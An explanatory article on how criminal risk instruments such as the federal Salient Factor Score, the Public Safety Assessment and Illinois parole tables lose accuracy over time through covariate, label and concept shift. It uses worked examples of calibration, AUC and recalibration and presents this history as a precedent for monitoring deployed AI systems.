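# Criminal risk instrument drift as a precedent for monitoring deployed AI systems

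## Risk instruments, validation and monitoring

A criminal risk instrument is a scoring rule that uses facts about a person, such as age and past convictions, to estimate the chance of a later event, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Courts, prisons and parole boards in the United States have used such rules since the 1930s. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), every state now appears to use some form of these instruments. Officials consult the scores when making decisions about pretrial release, sentences, prison housing, parole and supervision.

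Researchers build a risk instrument from the records of people whose outcomes are known, and officials then use it to estimate risk for people whose outcomes are not yet known. The estimates stay accurate only while the new people resemble the original ones in relevant ways. Drift is a change over time in how well a system in use performs, whether the world or the system has changed. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem because they test a system before release and the public then uses it in conditions that the tests did not cover. Criminal justice has about ninety years of experience with this problem in risk instruments, which may be a precedent for monitoring AI systems after release.

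### How a points-based instrument works

The Salient Factor Score, which the United States Board of Parole adopted to help decide when to release federal prisoners, is a convenient example because its designers published every item and weight. Hoffman and Beck (1974), in *Parole Decision-Making*, used the files of 902 people who left federal prisons in the first half of 1970. Clerks coded more than sixty facts about each person and traced their outcomes for two years after release. An outcome counted as unfavourable if the person received a new sentence of sixty days or more, returned to prison for breaking the conditions of release, or absconded with a warrant outstanding, and as favourable otherwise.

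The researchers then tested 66 variables against these outcomes, one at a time, and kept those with a statistically significant relationship. From these, they used their judgment to drop earlier arrests without a conviction because using them seemed unfair, escape history because it was rare, and several items that overlapped with others. Nine items remained.

| Item | Points | Favourable outcomes, in the same order |
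|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | none 2; one or two 1; three or more 0 | 88.5%; 72.5%; 60.1% |
| Prior incarcerations | none 2; one or two 1; three or more 0 | 80.9%; 66.4%; 56.6% |
| Age at first commitment | 18 or older 1; younger 0 | 71.0%; 56.6% |
| Present offence | no auto theft 1; auto theft 0 | 72.9%; 52.6% |
| Parole history | never revoked 1; revoked 0 | 73.4%; 52.3% |
| Drug history | no opiate or barbiturate use 1; otherwise 0 | 70.0%; 54.3% |
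| Schooling | 12th grade or equivalent 1; otherwise 0 | 72.8%; 64.2% |
| Employment | six months' verified work or study in the last two years at liberty 1; otherwise 0 | 72.2%; 60.9% |
| Living arrangement | plans to live with spouse or children 1; otherwise 0 | 82.5%; 62.9% |

An examiner adds up the points for a total between 0 and 11. A high total indicates a good prospect, the reverse of most later instruments. For example, a man with one earlier conviction, for which he served no time, receives 1 point for convictions and 2 for incarcerations. He receives 4 more because he first went to prison as an adult, his offence did not involve auto theft, he has never had parole revoked and he has no history of opiates or barbiturates. He receives nothing for the last three items because he left school early, had little work before his arrest and plans to live alone. His total is 7.

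Hoffman and Beck chose equal weights deliberately. Auto theft and schooling are each worth one point, although auto theft separates good from bad outcomes by 20 percentage points and schooling by fewer than 9. Earlier comparisons had found that more elaborate formulas fitted the original sample better but lost that advantage on new cases, and a clerk who only has to add small numbers makes fewer mistakes.

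The Board sorted the totals into four groups for daily use. The table below gives the published results as failure rates. The first column of rates covers the people whose records the researchers used to build the score, and the second covers 1,581 other people released in the same year.

| Score | Group | Unfavourable outcomes, construction sample | Unfavourable outcomes, validation samples |
|---|---|---|---|
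| 0–3 | Poor | 50.2% | 44.6% |
| 4–5 | Fair | 39.2% | 31.6% |
| 6–8 | Good | 22.6% | 20.9% |
| 9–11 | Very good | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| All | | 33.3% | 28.7% |

The man with 7 points falls in the "good" group. If he finished school in prison and planned to live with his wife, he would have 9 points and move to the "very good" group. The Board considered both his risk group and the severity of his offence when deciding his release date. It used a grid of four risk groups and six severity levels, in which each cell gave a customary range of months to serve. In the guidelines of the 1970s, an adult with a moderately serious offence and a "very good" score could expect 12 to 16 months, while someone with a very serious offence and a "poor" score could expect 55 to 65. Examiners could depart from the range if they explained why and a further examiner agreed. They could also set the score aside in writing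 if they thought it was substantially wrong.

Bail scores work in much the same way. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial tool, uses nine factors to predict three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new violent arrest. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the official guide, staff add up weighted points separately for each outcome. They convert the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6, where higher numbers mean higher risk, and the third to a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. Each county or court system writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, so the same score can lead to different treatment in different places. The judge makes the final decision.

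At sentencing, judges may see a score from a commercial instrument such as COMPAS. The score has a looser role there because judges weigh the likelihood of reoffending alongside other factors. The Department of Justice notes that developers usually use preset thresholds to convert a model's output into a label such as low, moderate or high risk, and that the labels' meanings vary between tools.

### From Illinois to the pretrial tools

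Parole prediction began after a scandal in Illinois. In 1926 the police found letters showing that a murdered deputy warden and other officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission, and one of its members, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, published a prediction method with 21 equally weighted factors in its 1928 report. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace its categories, which included race or nationality and "social types" such as the hobo and the gangster, to the belief that some people are criminal by nature. Illinois introduced the method in its prisons in 1933 and remained the only state with a parole prediction instrument until the 1960s.

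Lejins (1962), in *Parole Prediction*, listed the need to keep adjusting the tables among the matters that specialists had raised since the early days. On 1 November 1973 the federal parole board replaced an earlier version of the Salient Factor Score with the one described above. It had changed the definitions of two items, parole history and drug use, so examiners applied a slightly different score from the one Hoffman and Beck had tested. By April 1974 examiners had made more than 3,000 decisions with the revised score.

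Today's tools are built from much more data but are often no more complicated. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) reports that the foundation built the PSA from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions. The PSA's nine factors leave out work, schooling, drugs and family, all of which the parole score included. Other developers have moved to machine learning, in which a computer finds the weights and combinations of factors by itself, but the Department of Justice found in 2024 that conventional statistics still predominated.

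### Validation and its measures

Validation checks an instrument's predictions against recorded outcomes before use, and revalidation repeats the check later on newer cases. Hoffman and Beck held back two samples for validation, of 919 and 662 people. A local validation tests whether a tool built elsewhere works in a particular place. The A2J Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) compared scores from arrests between January 2016 and January 2020 with the rates of missed hearings and new arrests among the people the courts released. Each step up the scale came with a similar rise in the rate of new arrests, except perhaps between scores 2 and 4. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) covers the same tool in South Dakota, with 4,570 cases.

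A validation study can measure several things, and an instrument can do well on one and badly on another.

The *base rate* is the share of a whole group that has the predicted event. In the parole study it was 33.3% in the construction sample and 28.7% in the validation samples. The base rate determines the accuracy an instrument has to beat. Predicting success for every person in the validation samples would have been right 71% of the time.

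*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed rates. If an instrument is well calibrated, about 30% of the people given a 30% chance of a new arrest are arrested again. If the Board had used the construction sample's failure rates to forecast outcomes for the 1,581 people in the validation samples, it would have expected about 517 failures, but 454 occurred. The forecast would have been too high by roughly one seventh, even though all of these people had left prison within the same twelve months. Some error of this sort is therefore present from the first day, and anyone looking for drift has to distinguish it from later decay.

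*Discrimination*, in the statistical sense rather than the sense of unfair treatment, is how well the scores rank people, regardless of the predicted rates. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event receives a riskier score than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The counts that Hoffman and Beck published for the validation samples yield an AUC of about 0.67.

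An instrument can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. One that gave everyone in the validation samples the same 28.7% risk would have perfect calibration on average and an AUC of 0.5. If a programmer halved every probability from a well-calibrated model, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but every forecast would be half what it should be. A revalidation study that reports only an AUC can therefore miss a large error in the predicted rates.

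Both measures describe groups, and neither shows what a particular person will do. Hoffman and Beck compared their Salient Factor Score to a weather report. A 60% chance of rain means that it rained on 60% of similar days, which helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella but doesn't settle whether it will rain today. They also held that researchers must test any such device periodically, because it may become less useful as the population changes over time or from place to place.

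### Monitoring AI systems after release

The definition of AI that the Department of Justice applied in 2024 excluded no system for being too simple and covered even ordinary regression models, so the term does not clearly separate parole tables from modern software. It is more useful to distinguish predictive systems from general-purpose ones. A *predictive system* is a machine-learning model that estimates one defined outcome for each case, such as whether a defendant will miss a hearing. A *general-purpose AI system*, such as a chatbot or an agent built on a large language model, serves many tasks, from drafting contracts to giving medical advice, and has no single defined outcome. Base rate, calibration and AUC all require an event that either happened or did not, so they apply directly to a predictive system and only in part to a chatbot.

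The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, has defined terms that cover both. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define the post-deployment period as the time after an AI system goes into "at least partial working operation". Monitoring is any type of measurement in that period, whether continuous or occasional. It covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, but not wider effects such as those on the economy. Rao, Keller and colleagues focus on generative AI, which produces text or images, but state that the concepts are relevant to other forms of machine learning too.

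Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring from 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. The right-hand column below, which is not part of the NIST scheme, adds an example for a bail or parole score.

| Category | What NIST would have monitors ask | Example for a risk instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do scores still match recorded outcomes? |
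| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do complete scores reach the court before the hearing? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? | Do judges understand the scores, and how often do they depart from them? |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Can someone falsify an input, such as a job? |
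| Compliance | Does the system meet laws, standards and directives? | Does the court follow the state's rules on risk assessment? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Does use of the score change who waits for trial in jail? |

Revalidation belongs in the first row. A parole board that revalidated its score on schedule would have covered one of the six rows, though arguably the one the others depend on, since a judge gains little from understanding a score that no longer predicts anything. For general-purpose systems, even the first row is hard to fill in, and the people NIST consulted complained of a lack of trusted standards for doing so.

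Criminal risk instruments have a long and largely public record, and anyone can recompute a Salient Factor Score from 1974 by hand. But because the instruments were so simple, it is doubtful whether that record supports any reliable conclusions about monitoring far more complex AI systems. The parole score had nine inputs and one recorded outcome, and it stayed the same until officials changed it, whereas a chatbot can give different answers to the same request. Lessons that depend on the simplicity of the old instruments may not apply to AI systems, though lessons about how institutions maintain a tool they have come to rely on may still hold.

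## Three kinds of dataset shift and what each does to a score

Because the old instruments sort people into only a few groups, a reader can work out by hand how a change in the world affects their accuracy. Defendants may become older on average, reoffending may fall in every group, or a fact such as a juvenile record may stop predicting much. Each of these changes affects different statistics and calls for a different response from whoever maintains the score.

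Dataset shift is a difference between the data researchers used to build a model and the data it is now used on. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) found that the names for its varieties were inconsistent and that some published definitions of the same term contradicted each other. The paper proposed definitions that use two symbols. X is the facts about a person that go into the score, and Y is the outcome, which is 1 for a failure such as a new arrest and 0 otherwise. P(X) is the mix of people who come before the court, and P(Y) is the base rate. P(Y|X) is the chance of failure for people with a particular set of facts, and P(X|Y) is the mix of facts among people with a particular outcome.

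### What changes in each shift

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs (or "covariates"), while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the police start issuing citations for petty offences instead of taking people to jail. Fewer people with clean records then reach a bail hearing. A person with two old convictions and a missed hearing is still as likely to fail as before, but the average defendant is riskier, so the average forecast correctly goes up.

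*Label shift* is a change in P(Y), the distribution of the recorded outcome (the "label" in machine learning), while P(X|Y) stays the same. People who fail and people who succeed each resemble their earlier counterparts, but the proportions of the two groups differ. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who call this prior probability shift, confine it to problems where the outcome produces the facts, as a disease produces symptoms. Reoffending comes after the facts in the score, so by their standard pure label shift should be unusual in criminal justice.

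The clearest example comes from a mistake in a dataset. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores and later arrests for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and fairness researchers have used the file heavily since. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the file should have included only people ProPublica could follow for two years, but ProPublica had applied the cut-off date only to those who did not reoffend. The file therefore held 998 reoffenders too many, which raised its two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The extra people had similar scores to the other reoffenders, with 62% rated medium or high compared with 63% of the rest.

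The false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score, is 32.3% in both the faulty and the corrected file, and the AUC hardly differs. But the error inflated the share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended, from 52% to 61%. In Barenstein's counts, the correction multiplies the odds of reoffending (the number of reoffenders for each non-reoffender) by 0.69 both among people with low scores and among people with medium or high scores, and this equal change identifies label shift. Nothing in Broward County changed between the two versions, so the example illustrates the arithmetic of label shift but is no evidence of how often it happens.

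*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that people with the same facts now fail at a different rate. In its pure form, P(X) stays the same. *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* reports an experiment in which text messages to a public defender's clients raised attendance and cut pretrial incarceration by about 20%. The messages changed none of the facts that a bail score uses, so a score developed before them would now overstate the risk of missing court. Concept shift can also change which facts matter. Harvard Gazette's *How social change brings bias to predictive models used in criminal justice* describes a study of Chicago birth cohorts in which the relationship between arrest and factors such as childhood poverty changed.

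The definitions overlap, which the following table makes explicit. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out a similar scheme with finer subdivisions.

| Shift | Mix of people | Base rate | Facts among failures and successes | Risk for given facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | changes | may change | change | same |
| Label | changes | changes | same | changes, with one factor multiplying all the odds |
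| Concept (pure form) | same | may change | change | changes |

Real changes rarely involve only one kind of shift. If a state decriminalises possession of a drug, fewer people with drug records come to court, fewer of those released are arrested again, and an old drug arrest becomes a weaker sign of a new one. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought in 2012 that combined shifts were rarer than pure ones and, at the time, impossible to solve. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) write in *Drift Happens* that the types rarely occur in isolation. Their evidence is from portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts, but their view seems the better one for courts too, because a single reform can change whom the police arrest, whom judges release and what counts as a failure.

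### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an instrument sorts 3,000 defendants into three risk groups of 1,000, with predicted failure rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. It is perfectly calibrated at launch, so 900 people fail. Some years later the groups are the same size, but their outcomes have changed.

In case A, the odds of failure halve in every group. The 30% group starts with odds of 3 failures to 7 successes. Halving them gives 3 to 14, or 3 failures in every 17 people (17.6%). The 10% group's failure rate falls to 5.3% and the 50% group's to 33.3%. In case B, the middle and high groups swap failure rates, so people with a 30% forecast fail 50% of the time and people with a 50% forecast fail 30% of the time.

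| Group (forecast) | Failures and successes at launch | Case A: odds halve | Case B: two groups swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (10%) | 100 and 900 | 53 and 947 | 100 and 900 |
| Middle (30%) | 300 and 700 | 176 and 824 | 500 and 500 |
| High (50%) | 500 and 500 | 333 and 667 | 300 and 700 |
| All | 900 and 2,100 | 562 and 2,438 | 900 and 2,100 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The AUC compares every person who failed with every person who succeeded, which at launch makes 900 × 2,100 = 1,890,000 pairs. The score ranks a pair correctly when the person who failed is in the higher group. The 500 failures in the high group outrank the 900 + 700 successes below them, giving 800,000 correct pairs, and the 300 failures in the middle group outrank 900 successes, giving 270,000 more. Pairs within the same group are ties and count as half, so the 100 × 900 + 300 × 700 + 500 × 500 = 550,000 ties add 275,000.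 The AUC is (800,000 + 270,000 + 275,000) ÷ 1,890,000 = 0.71.

The same steps for case A give 333 × (947 + 824) + 176 × 947 = 756,415 correct pairs. The ties add 208,663, and dividing the sum by all 562 × 2,438 = 1,370,156 pairs gives 0.70. Case B has 300 × (900 + 500) + 500 × 900 = 870,000 correct pairs, and the ties again add 275,000. Dividing that sum by all 1,890,000 pairs gives 0.61.

Someone who checked only the ranking would therefore pass the instrument in case A, because a fall of 0.01 is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 3,000. But the instrument forecasts 900 failures and only 562 occur. If the court detained everyone with a forecast risk above 25%, it would hold the whole middle group for a risk that is now below 18%. In case B, the instrument would pass a check of the overall rate alone, because it forecasts 900 failures and 900 occur. The court would then supervise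 the high group most strictly even though the middle group fails more often.

Comparing forecast and observed rates within each group exposes both problems. This requires more cases than an overall check because each group must be large enough to give a stable rate.

Strictly speaking, cases A and B are both concept shift, because the group sizes did not change. If pure label shift had halved the odds, the rates within the groups would be the same as in case A, but the low group would have 1,118 people, the middle group 1,000 and the high group 882. The AUC would then be the same as at launch, so the small loss in case A arises only because the example holds the group sizes fixed.

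Case C shows covariate shift. The citation policy described above shrinks the low group from 1,000 people to 200 and leaves the other groups alone. The instrument forecasts 20 + 300 + 500 = 820 failures among 2,200 people, and the forecast for each group is correct. But the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.64, about two-thirds of the fall in case B, because fewer low-risk people remain to rank below the others.

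van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains why the two measures respond so differently. Discrimination depends on how the facts are distributed among failures and among successes, which is P(X|Y), while calibration depends on P(Y|X). When a model predicts a future event from present facts, as in medical prognosis, a new mix of people will normally move the AUC and leave a perfectly calibrated model calibrated. When a model infers a present cause from its effects, as in diagnosis, the reverse holds. He tested this on a review of heart-disease models, using 1,170 later validation studies, and found that AUC did vary more for the prognostic models. Only 16 of those studies concerned diagnostic models, however, so the comparison has little on one side of it.

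Risk instruments look like prognosis, which suggests that a fall in AUC alone is weak evidence of decay. But Van Amsterdam also describes predictions where a third factor causes both the facts and the outcome, as smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer. In those cases, neither P(Y|X) nor P(X|Y) reliably carries over to a new setting. Earlier and later arrests may both result partly from how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood. To the extent that they do, a change in patrols could disrupt both an instrument's calibration and its ranking.

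### Which repair fits which change

Case A needs only the simplest kind of recalibration. Many risk models add weighted facts to a constant, called the intercept, to get the logarithm of the odds, then convert that to a probability. Changing the intercept moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Halving the odds means adding ln(0.5), or −0.69. The middle group's log-odds go from −0.85 to −1.54, a probability of 17.6%, and the other two groups also come out right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast classifiers such as spam filters, also gives a single shift in log-odds as the correct repair for label shift. A paper instrument like the federal parole score is even easier to recalibrate, because officials would leave the points alone and print new failure rates beside the groups.

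The size of the shift has to be estimated from recent outcomes. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* cites Li and Yang's finding that as few as 50 labelled cases can recover most of the lost calibration. That seems optimistic for courts. In case A, 50 random defendants would produce about 9 failures, but chance alone could easily put the count anywhere from 4 to 15, and the unrepaired score would have forecast 15.

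An intercept adjustment does nothing for case B, because the overall forecast is already correct. More flexible recalibration does little better. Isotonic regression, a common method, requires that the new rates never fall as the score rises, so it would merge the middle and high groups and give both a 40% risk. The forecasts would be accurate on average, but the court could no longer tell apart two groups that fail at 30% and 50%. The remedy is to re-estimate the weights, giving more weight to facts that now go with failure and less to facts that have lost predictive value. This takes more data than a new intercept and changes people's places in the ranking, so the result is a new instrument that needs its own validation.

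Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, proves that no strictly increasing adjustment of the scores can change the likelihood ratio of a "high risk" flag, because the same people stay above the corresponding cut-off. This ratio is the proportion flagged among people who fail, divided by the proportion flagged among people who succeed. The limit is serious for rare outcomes. If 3% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and Pollanen puts current pretrial tools at roughly 2 to 6. With a ratio of 4, about 11% of flagged people would have such an arrest. Recalibration is still useful because it can make an instrument's estimate match that 11%, but it cannot raise the percentage.

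The base rate matters just as much to what a flag means. If the rate of violent arrest falls from 5% to 2%, the share of correct flags falls from 17% to under 8%, even with the same likelihood ratio of 4. If this were pure label shift, the AUC would not change.

A maintainer can tell which repair is needed by calculating how much the odds change in each group. In case A the odds in all three groups are multiplied by 0.5, so a single new intercept can correct the score. In case B they are multiplied by 1, 2.33 and 0.43, which no single intercept can correct. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) takes the same approach to loans. Standard corrections assume label shift, but the protocol treats a changed base rate as one possible explanation and tests whether the errors fit it. In criminal justice, even if the errors fit, the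 base rate may not have changed, because a change in whom judges release can alter the recorded outcomes in the same pattern.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, automated the choice of repair. They used 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 and evaluated the model on each year from 2010. Their rule could leave the model alone, recalibrate it, retrain it on the last three years, or both retrain and recalibrate it. They assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. Acting selectively cut the cost by about 73% compared with retraining every year, with a modest loss of discrimination. The saving is probably overstated, because they set the rule's thresholds on the same nine years they used to evaluate it.

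### What the inputs can reveal before any outcome is known

The designers of the parole score followed each person for two years to learn the outcome. During such a wait, the only new information is who has come before the court and what they scored, but that is enough to detect a change in P(X). In case C, a clerk counting the people in each group would notice within weeks that the low group had shrunk.

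If P(Y|X) has not changed, the clerk can also estimate how well the score now works before any new outcomes are known. Importance weighting does this by reusing old cases with known outcomes and giving more weight to the kinds of people who have become more common. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of this kind commonly assume an unchanged P(Y|X). In case C, each old record from the low group counts as a fifth of a person and the rest count in full. The weighted records correctly give an AUC of 0.64 and a failure rate of 37%. In cases A and B, the groups are the same size as before, so every weight is 1 and the method would give an AUC of 0.71 and 900 failures both times.

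Under label shift, P(X|Y) stays fixed while the base rate changes. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) shows that the new base rate can then be estimated from the inputs, and a maintainer can adapt the predictor without retraining it. Suppose the court finds 1,118 people in the low group, 1,000 in the middle and 882 in the high one. At launch, the high group held 55.6% of all failures and 23.8% of all successes. It now holds 29.4% of all defendants. If those two shares still apply, 17.6% of defendants must be failures, which gives a forecast of 529.

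But the same three counts are equally consistent with covariate shift, in which each group keeps its old rate and the forecast is 112 + 300 + 441 = 853 failures. The counts alone do not show whether the court should expect 529 failures or 853. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, covariate shift and label shift cannot be distinguished from the data alone. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) adds that, for a broader class of shifts that combines the two, the inputs do not determine the answer even if the maintainer knows that the shift belongs to that class. Choosing between the forecasts requires knowing why the counts changed, for instance that the police began issuing citations in March.

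Pure concept shift cannot be detected from the inputs alone, because it changes what happens to people after they arrive, P(Y|X), without changing who arrives, P(X). In cases A and B the court receives the same people with the same scores as at launch, so no test on those inputs, however sensitive, could distinguish the two cases from each other or from no change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) accordingly limits detection without outcomes to shifts in which the inputs change, with or without a change in P(Y|X). *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows the problem with artificial data, using different formulas to build two outcomes from the same pair of inputs. Tests on the inputs could not find the difference, and only a comparison of two models, one trained on each outcome, revealed it. Training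 the second model requires the new outcomes, which are unavailable in this setting.

A monitoring system can have this limit without anyone intending it. Rahman and Tabassum's rule, which is meant to avoid needless retraining, first measures how far the inputs have moved. If the movement is small, it takes no action, even when the outcomes already show poor calibration or ranking. In cases A and B the inputs do not move, so the rule would leave the instrument unchanged in both.

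Closing the gap requires comparing forecasts with outcomes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes a monitor that does this continuously, controls the rate of false alarms, and estimates when the change began. It raises an alarm when calibration changes and ignores errors present from the start. The parole score's original rates would have overforecast failures by a seventh within the first year, so the monitor would have to start from a corrected baseline. It also has to wait for outcomes. A maintainer could shorten the wait by comparing failures in the first three months after release with those in the same period for the original sample, though this would cover only people who fail quickly.

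## How long criminal risk instruments stayed accurate

Illinois was for decades the only state that used a parole table, and its officials were the first to learn how quickly one goes out of date. Each of the state's main prisons employed a sociologist-actuary, who scored prisoners and told the parole board how likely each was to break parole. In 1938 the sociologist-actuaries produced a table from the records of about 9,000 people paroled between 1925 and 1935. They counted a parole as a failure if the authorities issued a warrant for violating its terms.

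*Parole Prediction: Its History and Status* (Schuessler, 1955) describes two tests of the 1938 table. Michael Hakeem compared its forecasts with the outcomes of 1,108 people paroled in 1939 and 1940 and found that failure rates were consistently lower than forecast, by about 13 percent on average. Lloyd Ohlin, the research sociologist of the Illinois prison system, then followed 8,013 consecutive parolees from 1936 to 1944 and also found the forecasts too high.

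Parole violation in Illinois had been falling for most of that time, from 57% of people paroled in 1926 to 26% of those paroled in 1943. The average was 44% for 1925–35 and 29% for 1936–44, so a forecast based on the earlier period would have overestimated violations in the later one by about 50%. Ohlin found that the rate had fallen by a similar proportion in nearly all the score groups. People with good scores still did better than people with bad ones, so a check of the ranking alone would have missed the change. The table was only a year or two old when Hakeem tested it, but the paroles it was based on were between four and fifteen years old.

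The delay was hard to avoid because Illinois paroles lasted three years on average and could run to five. Officials who waited for complete outcomes would always be working with people released about five years earlier. Ohlin avoided most of the delay by estimating total violations from first-year violations. For each score group, he took old cases with complete outcomes and divided the number of violations over the whole parole by the number in the first year. These ratios changed slowly, so he could multiply them by the first-year violations of recent parolees. For example, if 30 of a score group's 200 recent parolees violate in the first year, and the old cases show 1.5 total violations for each first-year violation, the estimate is 45 violations, or 22.5%.

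In trials, Ohlin's estimates differed from the actual violation rates by an average of 2 percent. He proposed that officials repeat the calculation every year, dropping the oldest year of cases and adding the newest, so that the table would stay one year behind current parolees. The method works only if the timing of revocations doesn't change. If parole officers began to revoke people sooner without revoking more of them, the first-year count would rise, which would raise the forecast.

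Ohlin also rebuilt the table from 4,941 people paroled in the first half of the 1940s. He tested 27 factors for reliability, for how strongly they were linked to the outcome, and for whether they stayed consistently favourable or unfavourable over several periods. Twelve passed, including how often a prisoner's family wrote or visited and whether he had a suitable job waiting, but age and marital status did not.

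The mix of failures had changed in the meantime. In tables from the 1920s and early 1930s, new crimes outnumbered rule violations among failures with poor scores. In the 1940s table, rule violations were more common in every score group. Of every 100 parolees with the worst scores, 62 had a warrant for breaking the rules and 13 for a new crime. Ohlin thought the authorities had begun to take persistent rule-breaking more seriously. The total violation rate alone would not have revealed this change.

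An instrument can also predict less well on new cases soon after it is built. Schuessler reports that Barkev Sanders built a table from 5,683 people released from federal prisons between July 1933 and June 1934, and failure rates rose regularly from low-risk to high-risk scores. When Sanders applied the table to 2,838 people released in the next six months, the pattern became erratic. Schuessler thought this might well be due to chance. George Vold had already split 1,192 Minnesota cases randomly into two halves and found that people with the same score failed at somewhat different rates in each. Any estimate of how fast accuracy declines has to allow for this chance variation.

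### Cohort bias in Chicago

The Illinois table's failure rates needed updating more than its weights did, but a modern study from the same state found that the weights had changed too.

*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) used data on 1,057 people from a long-running study of Chicago children. Cohort bias is the systematic error that comes from applying a model built on people born in one period to people born in another. The older cohort was born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger one in the mid-1990s. Interviewers had visited both cohorts' families at home and recorded the same facts at roughly the same ages. The researchers used Illinois arrest records up to 2020 to determine whether each person was arrested between the ages of 17 and 24.

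They trained their models on the older cohort only, using two sets of risk factors. The short set had six well-known ones: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, the caregiver's marital status and the caregiver's immigrant generation. The full set had 35, including neighbourhood conditions. They tried four methods, from ordinary logistic regression to random forests, which combine many decision trees. Results were similar across methods, and the table shows two of the models. Lasso is a form of regression that shrinks the weights to avoid fitting noise.

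| Model trained on the older cohort | Measure | Older cohort | Younger cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 6 factors | AUC | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| | Calibration slope | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Lasso regression, 35 factors | AUC | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| | Calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The calibration slope comes from regressing outcomes on the model's forecasts. A slope of 1 means that forecasts and outcomes agree. With a slope of 0.53, people with a forecast of 40% have an arrest rate of about 21%. The six-factor model therefore overpredicted arrest in the younger cohort by 89% (1 ÷ 0.53 = 1.89), and the lasso model did so by 56%. Calibration normally worsens somewhat when a model is applied to people other than those it was built on, but rarely this much. The lasso model still ranked people almost as well as before, and its AUC of 0.712 would look respectable in a validation report.

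As a second test of the ranking, Montana and colleagues trained new models on the younger cohort and compared the people whom the old and new models placed in the riskiest quarter. Across eight pairs of models, the overlap averaged 53%, ranging from 44% to 64%. Two quarters chosen at random would overlap by 25%. As a control, they ranked the older cohort using the different methods and factor sets, and the top quarters overlapped by 65% to 98%. They concluded that the change of cohort had caused the disagreement.

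The control does not fully support that conclusion, because all its models were trained on the same people, whereas the main comparison changed both the cohort and the training sample. Two models trained on different halves of one cohort would also disagree somewhat, as Vold's halves did in Minnesota, so sampling noise may explain part of the low overlap. The evidence on the predicted rates is much stronger.

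#### Attempts to remove the bias

The researchers tried several ways to remove the overprediction. They first added a record of arrest at 17 or 18 and predicted arrest between 19 and 24. The slopes rose to 0.60 and 0.74, which still meant overprediction of 67% and 35%. Results were similar when they used arrests from 17 to 21 to predict arrest from 22 to 24, and when they used juvenile arrests from the age of 10. The overprediction also remained when they restricted the test to people with very low self-control or to the quarter with the highest forecasts.

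Leaving out drug arrests, over which police have a lot of discretion, gave nearly identical results. Adding neighbourhood census figures from three points in childhood made no difference. The bias appeared among Black and Latino participants and in the remaining, mostly white group, with slopes for the six-factor model between 0.45 and 0.60. It was therefore distinct from racial bias, though it could add to racial inequality if courts acted on the inflated scores.

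Montana and colleagues then compared the weights in a six-factor model trained on each cohort. The table below shows some of these weights. A positive weight raises the forecast. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the true weights were the same.

| Factor | Older cohort | Younger cohort | P-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.770 | −1.696 | below 0.001 |
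| Male | 0.651 | 0.615 | 0.84 |
| Low self-control | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.88 |
| Family poverty | 0.209 | −0.112 | 0.07 |
| Single caregiver | 0.162 | 0.675 | 0.007 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.498 | 0.453 | 0.001 |

The change in the intercept multiplies the odds of arrest by 0.40, which lowers the chance of arrest from about 32% to 16% for a person at the reference value of every factor. The weights for sex and self-control barely changed, but those for family circumstances did, and having an immigrant caregiver went from a sign of low risk to a sign of higher risk.

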